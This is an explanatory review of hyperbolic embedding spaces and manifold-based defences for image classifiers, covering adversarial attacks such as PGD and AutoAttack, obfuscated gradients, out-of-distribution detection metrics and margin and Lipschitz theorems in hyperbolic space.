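# Hyperbolic embeddings and manifold-based defences for robust machine learning

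## Curved embedding spaces, data manifolds and tests of robustness

An image classifier assigns an image one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples. They fail in two ways that accuracy on ordinary test images does not measure. First, a small, deliberate change to an image can make the network mislabel it, even when a person would notice no change. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Second, a network trained only on images of animals and vehicles will still label a photograph of a cake as an animal or a vehicle, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that resemble nothing in the training data.

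Researchers have tried to repair both failures with geometry, but they use the word "manifold" for two different things. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. Some researchers use the word for a curved space that an engineer chooses, instead of a flat one, for the network to represent images in. Others use it for a thin, low-dimensional surface that natural images are conjectured to fill within the space of all possible pixel arrays. The two ideas are independent, so an engineer can adopt a curved space without accepting the conjecture, or accept it and still use an ordinary network. This section calls the first an "embedding space" and the second a "data manifold".

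### Hyperbolic space

An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input just before it decides on a label. These lists are usually points in flat, Euclidean space. The most studied curved alternative is hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature. The circumference of a circle grows in proportion to its radius in a flat plane, but in a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1 it is 2π sinh(r), which grows exponentially. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of about 31 in the flat plane and about 466 in the hyperbolic one.

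Computing in this space requires coordinates. The Poincaré ball is the most common choice: for curvature −c it consists of all points x with c‖x‖² < 1, so for c = 1 it is the inside of an ordinary ball of radius 1. The distance between two points, which Mettes, Ghadimi Atigh and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, give along with the other standard formulas, becomes in this notation

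d(x, y) = (1/√c) · arcosh( 1 + 2c‖x − y‖² / [(1 − c‖x‖²)(1 − c‖y‖²)] ).

Measured from the centre, this simplifies to (1/√c) · ln[(1 + √c‖x‖)/(1 − √c‖x‖)]. The denominators shrink to zero towards the edge of the ball, so the edge is infinitely far away. The conformal factor,

λ(x) = 2/(1 − c‖x‖²),

converts a very small step in coordinates at x into its true hyperbolic length. ("Conformal" means that the coordinates distort lengths but leave angles alone.) For c = 1 the numbers run as follows.

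| Euclidean radius | Hyperbolic distance from centre | Conformal factor | True length of a 0.001 step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.7 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 10.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 100.5 | 0.1 |

All points at a hyperbolic distance of more than 5.29 from the centre lie in the last hundredth of the radius, and a step that is negligible at the centre is fifty times as long at radius 0.99.

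Researchers first used hyperbolic space to embed trees. In a tree where every node has two children, the number of nodes doubles at each level. The volume of flat space grows only polynomially with radius, so it soon has too little room to keep the branches apart, while hyperbolic space grows fast enough to hold them. Distances in hyperbolic space also behave much as they do in a tree, where the path between two leaves on different branches must go back through their common ancestor. For two points at radius 0.99 in perpendicular directions, the shortest route has length 9.89, while the detour through the centre has length 10.59. The direct route is therefore less than 7% shorter, compared with 29% in flat space. Computer vision researchers took an interest because many label sets form trees (a spaniel is a dog, a dog is a mammal).

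The Lorentz model, or hyperboloid model, describes the same space in different coordinates. It represents d-dimensional hyperbolic space as one sheet of a hyperboloid in d + 1 dimensions, consisting of the points with x₀² − (x₁² + … + x_d²) = 1 and x₀ > 0. For curvature −1, the distance between points x and y is arcosh(x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − x_d y_d). Points far from the origin lie close to the edge of the Poincaré ball but have large coordinates on the hyperboloid. For example, a point at radius 0.99 in the ball has x₀ ≈ 99.5. Distances are the same in both models, but rounding errors and ease of computation differ.

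A network that starts with ordinary layers needs some way of getting from flat features into the ball. This is the job of the exponential map, which takes a tangent vector (a direction and a speed at some point) and returns the place a traveller would reach by following the straightest possible path for one unit of time. At the centre of the ball it is

exp₀(v) = tanh(√c‖v‖) · v/(√c‖v‖).

The map keeps the direction of v but shortens it. For c = 1, feature vectors of length 1 and 3 map to points at radii 0.76 and 0.995. Their hyperbolic distances from the centre are 2 and 6, exactly twice the original lengths.

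*Clipped Hyperbolic Classifiers Are Super-Hyperbolic Classifiers* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual hybrid network. Ordinary layers turn the image into a flat feature vector, the exponential map carries that vector into the ball, and a hyperbolic output layer scores each class by the embedding's distance from that class's Poincaré hyperplane, a curved boundary. Training rewards large distances, so it pushes embeddings towards the edge of the ball, where gradients vanish and learning stalls. To counter this, Guo, Wang and colleagues cap the length of the flat feature vector. Most early "hyperbolic" classifiers are hybrids, with one curved layer on top of an otherwise conventional model, whereas a fully hyperbolic network does all its computation in curved space.

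### Threat models

Let f be a classifier and x an image that it correctly labels y. An adversarial example is an image x′ close to x with f(x′) ≠ y. The threat model defines what counts as close and what the attacker may know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The adversary's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. The capability is nearly always a limit ε on the size of the change, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change.

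CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the results in this field, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 steps on a 0–255 scale. Using all of that budget moves the image an ℓ₂ distance of 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. The ℓ₂ attacker, however, can change a single number by 127 steps. Accuracies under the two norms are therefore not comparable, and an accuracy "under attack" is almost meaningless unless the norm and budget are given.

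A white-box attacker has the model's weights and code, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and co-authors adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a replaceable key secret or draw fresh random numbers for each input, but may not rely on keeping the method secret. Carlini and co-authors also concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within 8/255. They argue for using them anyway because the limit is precise enough to make claims falsifiable, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

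### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The standard attacks reuse the machinery of training. Training computes the gradient of a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the network with weights θ gets x wrong, and adjusts θ to lower it. An attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

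x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Every number in the image moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

This crude method works, they argue, because networks behave too linearly. Suppose one unit computes a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs with weights of size 0.1. If the attacker moves each input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes are invisible individually but all push the sum the same way, shifting it by 0.031 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. Changes with random signs would typically shift it by less than 0.2. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

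Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects its course after each:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π returns the result to the nearest image within the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each number. The attack usually starts at a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that the gradients point in a useful direction, but a defence can stop them from doing so while leaving all the adversarial examples in place.

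PGD can fail for ordinary reasons even against undefended models. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two causes, the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant produces this confidence without changing any of its decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little success. When Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, the apparent robustness disappeared.

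Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls
- Auto-PGD aimed at specific wrong classes, with a loss that uses ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply tries out changes, up to 5,000 queries per image

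An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the set to more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the gap was more than ten points. They proposed the set as a minimal test for new defences and said explicitly that it was not the ultimate attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard.

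### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible attack within that budget, because a better attack may find errors that the tested one missed. Finding the true worst case almost always takes too much computation.

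The defence with the best record against such attacks is adversarial training, which Mądry and co-authors write as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow's group had already tried a version with FGSM, which takes less computation. This training cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, because noise rarely points in a harmful direction and so teaches the network little.

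*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarises the robustness that adversarial training has achieved and the accuracy lost in exchange. Across the 98 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, accuracy averages 87.5% on unaltered ("clean") images and 53.4% under AutoAttack. The most robust entry reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary classifier. That entry also uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, so AutoAttack alone is weak evidence of its robustness. *MeanSparse* (2024) does test a smaller network with an attack designed around the suppression step. This attack lowered accuracy more than 50-step PGD did, but most of the benefit remained. The relevant comparison for a geometric defence on the same dataset and perturbation budget is the 75% accuracy under attack, because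 an undefended network, which PGD usually reduces to roughly zero, is much too easy to beat.

### Adaptive attacks and obfuscated gradients

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Running PGD or AutoAttack with default settings does not qualify, however strong these attacks are, because they were tuned on older defences. An adaptive attacker works out why the standard attack fails and changes whatever is responsible, such as the loss function, the number of steps or the part of the system under attack.

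When a defence only appears robust, its gradients are often the reason. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call gradients obfuscated when a defence makes them useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain. They distinguish three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some component is not differentiable or is numerically unstable; an attacker can replace that component with a smooth approximation. Stochastic gradients change at every evaluation because the defence is random; an attacker can average them over many draws. Gradients can also explode or vanish over a very long chain of computation, in which case an attacker can search over a different set of variables. The researchers tested nine defences from a single 2018 conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of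 these completely and one in part. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

Certain results in a paper's own tables should make a reader suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one. The many-step attack could always have found the same point, so it must be getting stuck.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it.
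- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none.
- Accuracy stays level as the budget grows, or never falls to zero with an unlimited one.

The last sign follows from the range of pixel values. When they lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can beat chance. If the reported accuracy curve levels off at 40%, the attack has failed, and the 40% does not measure the model's robustness.

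These checks take little effort and are still useful. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from small random probes. It finds PGD stronger on every type of model except one, where it reports gradient masking, a broader term for the same problem. Passing the checks proves less than failing them. Athalye's group warn that their list may not catch every case, and defences that use randomness tend to defeat gradient-free attacks too.

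A good AutoAttack score can greatly overstate a defence's robustness, as the case of "Ensemble everything everywhere" shows. This defence feeds noisy copies of an image at several resolutions into a network and combines the predictions of several layers with an operation called CrossMax. Its proponents had an unusually persuasive argument. When they attacked the model with no limit on the size of the perturbation, the changes looked to a human like the target class, which is typical of truly robust models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the model and attacked it in stages on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

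| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

None of the steps in that table needed a new idea. The changes often did look like the target class, but the model was still fragile, so an appealing explanation of why the defence should work did not show that it would withstand a proper attack. Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of this evaluation had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size, and the defence's proponent found it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) criticise unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets more generally.

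An attack described as adaptive in a defence's own paper is not enough to show that the defence is robust either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although nearly all had come with adaptive evaluations. Many of those evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Several defences, when combined with adversarial training, were also less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak to teach the model much. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown over thirty published defences to be ineffective. Given that record, if a new defence has been tested only against standard attacks, it is sensible to assume initially that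 a determined attacker would do considerably better.

### Scoring the detection of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input for how familiar it looks and rejects those below a threshold. To test one, researchers mix images from the training classes with images from elsewhere, usually another dataset, and report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%, while perfect detection gives 100% and 0%.

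A detector can do well on AUROC but poorly on FPR95. Suppose that of 20 familiar images, 17 score 0.9, two score 0.5 and one scores 0.2, while of 10 unfamiliar images, four score 0.6 and six score 0.1. There are 200 possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The familiar image scores higher in all 170 pairs involving the top 17, and in 18 of the 30 pairs involving the other three, so AUROC is 188/200, or 94%. Accepting 19 of the 20 familiar images requires a threshold of 0.5, which also lets in four of the 10 unfamiliar ones, so FPR95 is 40%.

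Neither number comes from a test with an adversary. The unfamiliar images in a benchmark are ordinary photographs or textures that nobody has altered to look familiar, so a detector can score highest and still have no resistance to an attacker who knows its scoring rule.

### What each geometric defence supposes

Hyperbolic embeddings might protect against adversarial examples because hyperbolic space has so much room away from its centre. A network can place many classes far apart, even in few dimensions, while related classes share a region as they would share a branch of a tree. A small change to the image should then rarely move its embedding across a class boundary. However, the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, while the extra room is in the embedding space. The protection therefore depends on how far the network's layers move the embedding for a given change in pixels. The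 conformal factor increases this distance away from the centre, and at radius 0.99 the same shift in coordinates covers about fifty times the distance it would at the centre. Whether the wider gaps between classes are enough to offset this effect is an empirical question, and the fair test is to compare two networks that differ only in geometry under the same attack.

A clear win for the hyperbolic network in that test could mean that the network is more robust or that the attack works less well on it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks*, van Spengler, Zahálka and Mettes (2024) note early evidence that attacks built for Euclidean models do worse against hyperbolic ones, and suggest that the attacks may not suit the geometry. Obfuscated gradients could also weaken an attack. The gradients that Guo and co-authors saw vanish in training pass through the same exponential map that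 a white-box attacker has to differentiate, so embeddings near the edge could make adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them.

The hypothesis for OOD detection is that an embedding's distance from the centre indicates how familiar the image is. Training pushes the embeddings of familiar images outwards but not those of unfamiliar ones, which may therefore stay closer to the centre. In a hybrid network, though, this distance is exactly twice the length of the flat feature vector, so ranking inputs by either gives the same AUROC. The score can therefore be computed without hyperbolic geometry, and if hyperbolic networks detect unfamiliar inputs better with it, the improvement comes from how the curved output layer shapes the features during training.

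In 2014, Goodfellow and co-authors compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up on naturally occurring data and collapses at points of low probability. If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the surface formed by natural images, they are in regions where training never constrained the network. Moving an input back to the nearest point on the surface before classifying it, a form of purification, should then undo the attack. This works only if the adversarial examples are off the surface, the defender's learned model of the surface is accurate to well within ε, and the purified image belongs to the right class. The linear account of adversarial examples in the same paper gives no particular reason to expect the first condition to hold, since thousands of small aligned changes could also mislead a classifier at a natural image. The attacker also knows about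 the purification step and can look for inputs that it moves to the wrong place.

A detector can use the same geometric picture without having to recover the original input. It measures how far an input lies from the surface and rejects it if the distance is too large. An attacker must then find an input that is both misclassified and close to the surface, and the hypothesis is that few inputs within the perturbation budget meet both conditions. Testing this requires an attack that pursues both conditions together, and a count of how many clean images the detector rejects.

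## What has been proved about margins and stability in hyperbolic space

If the extra room in hyperbolic space protects a classifier, the classifier should have a large margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training example. Researchers have proved theorems about the size of such margins and about layers that never push two points further apart. All of these theorems concern points already in hyperbolic space, so they do not apply directly to changes in pixels.

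### Training a linear classifier under attack

The perceptron learns a linear boundary by going through the examples and adjusting the boundary whenever one falls on the wrong side. *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space* (Weber, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) adapts it to the Lorentz model. The Lorentz distance formula contains the expression x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − x_d y_d, written here as x ∗ y. A vector w with w ∗ w = −1 defines a boundary (the points x where w ∗ x = 0), and the sign of w ∗ x gives the label. The signed distance of x from this boundary is arsinh(w ∗ x).

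In the adversarial version, the attacker may move each training point by a hyperbolic distance of up to α. The algorithm looks for a misclassified point within that budget and updates w on it, using the correct label. Weber and colleagues assume two classes that some boundary w̄ separates with margin γ, the best possible. They conclude that the algorithm stops after O(cosh α / sinh γ) updates, with a margin of at least γ / cosh α. Their proof tracks the product w ∗ w̄. Each update raises it by at least sinh γ / cosh α, and they argue that it cannot rise past a fixed limit, so the updates must end. With the constant from the proof, the bound is about 10.6 · cosh α / sinh γ updates. For γ = 1 it gives:

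| Budget α | Most updates needed | Stated margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 34 | 0.27 |

There is good reason to doubt this theorem, because it rests on a lemma that w̄ still separates the attacked points with margin γ / cosh α. But an attacker who pushes a point straight at the boundary reduces its distance to the boundary by exactly α. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the remaining distance is 0.5, while the lemma gives a margin of 0.89. With α = 2, the point ends up on the wrong side. The Euclidean result that Weber and colleagues cite for comparison has a margin of γ − α, and a direct push reduces the distance by the same amount in both geometries.

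The convergence claim is also in dispute. Chien, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Highly Scalable and Provably Accurate Classification in Poincaré Balls*, report that the underlying perceptron fails to converge in practice, even without an attacker. An overlapping group makes the same objection in *Linear Classifiers in Product Space Forms* (Tabaghi, Pan and colleagues, 2021). One step of the original proof requires −w ∗ w̄ to be at least 1, which is false whenever the two boundaries cross. For example, the product is 0 if they cross at right angles. Neither the rate nor the margin should count as established, and the companion result for gradient descent uses the same lemma.

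Chien and colleagues replace the algorithm with one whose proof follows the classical Euclidean argument. They map the points to a flat tangent space and weight each one so that its score equals the hyperbolic sine of its distance from the boundary. If the ideal boundary passes through the centre and every point lies within distance R of the centre, each mistake moves w towards the ideal direction by at least sinh γ and increases the squared length of w by at most sinh² R. The algorithm therefore makes at most (sinh R / sinh γ)² mistakes. For γ = 1, this is 9 mistakes at R = 2 but about 7,200 at R = 5.29, which is radius 0.99 in the Poincaré ball. The theorem covers only training on clean points.

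Tabaghi and colleagues prove that linear classifiers are equally flexible in flat, spherical and hyperbolic space. In d dimensions, they can realise every labelling of some set of d + 1 points, but of no larger set. Any advantage of one space over another must therefore come from how well the data fit it. Weber and colleagues argue that if the data form a tree with N nodes, the standard flat embedding uses on the order of log² N dimensions and can shrink the margin by a factor of order log³ N, while an embedding in the hyperbolic plane leaves it almost unchanged. They assume that both embeddings separate the classes and put the root at the centre.

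Their experiments are consistent with this. On two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, training with larger budgets produced larger margins. In another test, the hyperbolic classifier made no test errors in 8 dimensions, while a flat one still had trouble in 16. However, the hyperbolic embeddings were computed from the tree of labels, not by a network from the pixels. The experiments therefore show that hyperbolic space suits trees, but they don't test whether an image encoder would produce such an arrangement or keep it under attack.

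### Margins near the edge of the ball

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, study margins in CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of label texts. Their margin is the distance from the image to the nearest wrong label minus its distance to the right one, multiplied by a constant λ. They place the image and all the labels at the same Euclidean radius η in the Poincaré ball, so that only the angles between them matter. Let θ be the image's angle to the right label and θ′ its angle to the nearest wrong one. For c = 1 and λ = 1, applying the distance formula twice gives

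m(η) = arcosh(1 + A(1 − cos θ′)) − arcosh(1 + A(1 − cos θ)), where A = 4η² / (1 − η²)².

Near the centre the margin grows in proportion to η. Near the edge A becomes very large and cancels out, which leaves ln[(1 − cos θ′)/(1 − cos θ)]. With the wrong label at 90 degrees, the formula gives:

| Radius η | Margin, image aligned with its label | Margin, image 10° off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 1.45 |
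| 0.9 | 5.20 | 3.70 |
| 0.99 | 9.89 | 4.18 |
| 0.999 | 14.51 | 4.19 |

The margin is unbounded only if the image embedding points in exactly the same direction as its label embedding. If the directions differ by ten degrees, the margin is at most 4.19, however close to the edge of the ball the embeddings lie. In practice, Dong and colleagues keep embeddings slightly inside the ball for numerical stability, so the margin is bounded even when the directions match exactly.

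Dong and colleagues contrast this with a Euclidean margin of 2λη² for an aligned image, which stays below 2λ when η is below 1. This comparison makes hyperbolic space look better than it should, because only coordinates in the ball have to stay within radius 1. It is fairer to compare the two at the same feature length before the exponential map. At length 5, an aligned image has a hyperbolic margin of 19.3, while the Euclidean formula gives 50. Neither figure is a good measure of robustness, because λ can rescale both and the theorem does not include the attacker's budget. They use the theorem to motivate adversarial training at several levels of a label tree, and they measure the resulting robustness by experiment.

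### Layers that cannot spread points apart

A more direct approach is to limit how much a network can amplify a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so a 1-Lipschitz function never increases a distance. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network. Murari, Ghirardelli and colleagues (2026) construct such layers in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds* for a family of spaces without positive curvature that includes hyperbolic space.

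They build them from Busemann functions, which measure how far a point is from a destination at infinity. Choose a point ξ on the edge of the Poincaré ball and let γ(s) be the position of a traveller who has gone a distance s from the centre straight towards ξ. The Busemann function is

b(x) = lim (s → ∞) [ d(γ(s), x) − s ] = ln( ‖ξ − x‖² / (1 − ‖x‖²) ),

where the second expression holds for c = 1. It is 0 at the centre, −1.10 at radius 0.5 in the direction of ξ, and +1.10 at radius 0.5 in the opposite direction. It behaves like a height that falls by one for every unit travelled towards ξ.

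Each layer moves every point towards ξ by a distance a(b) that depends only on the point's height. Such a layer could drive two points apart in two ways. The paths could diverge, but in hyperbolic space all paths towards the same ξ draw together, so this cannot happen as long as no point moves away from ξ. That is why Murari and colleagues require a(b) ≥ 0, a condition that flat space, where the paths are parallel, does not need. Alternatively, the higher point could overshoot the lower one. To limit this they require the slope of a(b) to lie between 0 and 2. In their notation a(b) = τλφ′(λb + β), where τ is the step size, λ and β are learned numbers and φ is a convex function, so the condition on the slope becomes

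0 ≤ τλ²φ″ ≤ 2.

When λ = 1, β = 0 and φ(s) = ½ max(0, s)², a point at positive height b moves a distance τb. If two points on the same path start at heights 1 and 2, a step size of τ = 0.5 moves them to 0.5 and 1, which halves the gap. At τ = 2 they land at −1 and −2, still one unit apart. At τ = 3 they land at −2 and −4, which doubles the gap, so the limit of 2 is exact. In general, the proof splits a small displacement into a part along the path and a part across it. The step does not lengthen the first part, nor the second, because the paths converge. The two parts remain perpendicular, so the total length cannot grow.

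These layers yield a certificate, a guarantee that no attack up to a given size can change the label. Murari and colleagues classify a point by its nearest prototype, a learned reference point for each class. Suppose that after all the layers the nearest prototype is at distance 1.0 and the next is at 1.8. A change of size δ in the input can raise the first distance and lower the second by at most δ each, so no change smaller than 0.4 can alter the label.

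Murari and colleagues tested the layers on 4,000 artificial points in the Poincaré disk, using PGD adapted to hyperbolic distance with 200 steps and 20 random restarts. They compared three networks, each trained three times:

- one with Busemann layers
- one restricted to isometries, which are rigid motions of the space
- an unconstrained residual network (ResNet), whose layers add learned changes to their input

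In the first task, one class formed a disc and the other a ring around it. The Busemann network and the ResNet both reached almost perfect clean accuracy. Their robust accuracy, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.4, was 88.6% and 88.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for an ideal circular boundary. The constraint therefore made almost no difference to robustness. The isometric network reached only about 60.8% on clean points, so the Busemann layers added useful flexibility.

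The second task had 12 classes arranged in sectors. The ResNet had higher accuracy on clean points, 92.7% against 88.7% for the constrained networks, but at a budget of 0.4 its accuracy fell to 38.7%, while theirs was 62.6%. This is good evidence for limiting the Lipschitz constant, but weaker evidence for Busemann layers, because the isometric network did about as well. That network applies rigid motions and then a nearest-prototype rule, which is equivalent to using a nearest-prototype rule on the original points, so a very simple classifier was enough to get the benefit.

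### From hyperbolic distance to pixels

In the disk experiment, the input is a point in hyperbolic space, and both the attack and the guarantee use hyperbolic distance. In a hybrid image classifier, the ordinary layers and the exponential map can each enlarge a change in pixels before it reaches the curved output layer.

The effect of the exponential map follows from the definitions. When c = 1, the map places a feature vector of length ℓ at hyperbolic distance R = 2ℓ from the centre. Lengthening the vector by a small δ moves the embedding outwards by 2δ. A sideways shift of δ turns the vector by δ/ℓ radians. A hyperbolic circle of radius R has circumference 2π sinh(R), so the embedding moves sinh(R) · δ/ℓ, which equals 2δ · sinh(R)/R. The map therefore stretches sideways shifts sinh(R)/R times as much as outward ones.

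This ratio determines how much protection a hyperbolic margin offers. For a boundary through the centre, an embedding at distance R with margin m lies at an angle φ from the boundary, where sinh(m) = sinh(R) · sin(φ). The smallest change to the flat feature vector that reaches the boundary has size ℓ · sin(φ), which equals (R/2) · sinh(m)/sinh(R). The last column of the table gives this size for a margin of 1.

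| Feature length ℓ | Distance R from centre | Sideways stretch sinh(R)/R | Feature shift that crosses a margin of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.8 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 6 | 34 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,101 | 0.0005 |

At R = 10, a feature shift of 0.0045 is enough to overcome a margin of 3. That is about a seventieth of the shift needed to overcome a margin of 1 at R = 2. Comparing hyperbolic margins between networks, or between images at different distances from the centre, can therefore rank their robustness in the wrong order.

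These results do not imply that the curved layer weakens the classifier. In the formulation of Chien and colleagues, the label depends only on which side of a flat hyperplane the tangent vector lies. If the boundary passes through the centre, an ordinary linear classifier on the same features makes the same decision, and an attacker faces the same task. The hyperbolic margin expresses the distance in different units. Other boundaries are curved in feature space and can produce different labels, but the same stretching applies to the embeddings. Curvature could still help by changing what the ordinary layers learn during training, but none of these theorems addresses that.

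A Lipschitz bound gives a rough robustness certificate for a hyperbolic classifier, but the certificate is weak. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the ordinary layers, from the ℓ₂ distance between images to the distance between feature vectors, and let L be a cap on feature length, like the one Guo and colleagues use. The network's Lipschitz constant from pixels to hyperbolic space is then at most K · sinh(2L)/L. With K = 1 and L = 1 this is 3.63, so an attacker with the usual ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 can move an embedding by at most 1.81. Under a nearest-prototype rule, the label is safe if the second-nearest prototype is more than 3.63 further away than the nearest. If the prototypes also lie within distance 2 of the centre, the largest possible gap is 4, so very few images could qualify. A flat classifier with the same K and L needs a gap of more than 1 out of a possible 2. With L = 5, the hyperbolic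 network would need a gap of about 2,200 when the maximum is 20, so no image could qualify.

This bound is pessimistic because it assumes the worst stretch everywhere and in every direction. A tighter bound would use each image's own embedding and limit sideways and outward movement separately. It would still need a proved limit on K, which ordinary training does not provide, and a limit on how far from the centre an attack can push an embedding. To certify a useful share of test images, the remaining gap between classes would have to exceed the movement the bound allows. To show that the geometry helps, the certified accuracy would also have to be higher than that of a flat network under the same constraint on K.

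Murari and colleagues suggest another route by extending their theorem to arrays of hyperbolic points, such as an image in which each pixel is a hyperbolic point. Such a network would have no ordinary encoder and so no unknown K. It would convert flat to hyperbolic distance only through a fixed map on the colour values. If that map were the exponential map, with three colour values between 0 and 1, it would stretch distances by a factor of at most 9.2, and scaling the colours down first would bring this factor closer to its minimum of 2. Murari and colleagues leave applications to images for later work, so the accuracy of such a network on photographs is an open question.

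## Theory and synthetic experiments on adversarial examples and the data manifold

The usefulness of a defence based on the data manifold depends mainly on where adversarial examples lie. A projection defence, which moves each input to the nearest point on the manifold before classifying it, helps only against off-manifold adversarial examples, such as images to which an attacker has added faint noise that no camera would produce. An on-manifold adversarial example is a natural image that the classifier gets wrong, such as a legible handwritten 8 with an unusual tail. Projection does not change such an image, so the misclassification remains.

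*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes the cause of adversarial examples as an open problem. Still, theory and small experiments show fairly clearly where these examples lie.

### Codimension

The codimension of a surface is the number of independent directions that lead off it, which is d − k for a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional input space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 dimensions. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the codimension would be about 3,050.

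Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that high codimension is a main reason why adversarial examples are so common. A classifier can label every natural image correctly and still misclassify points just off the data manifold. To be robust, it has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has all d dimensions of the input space.

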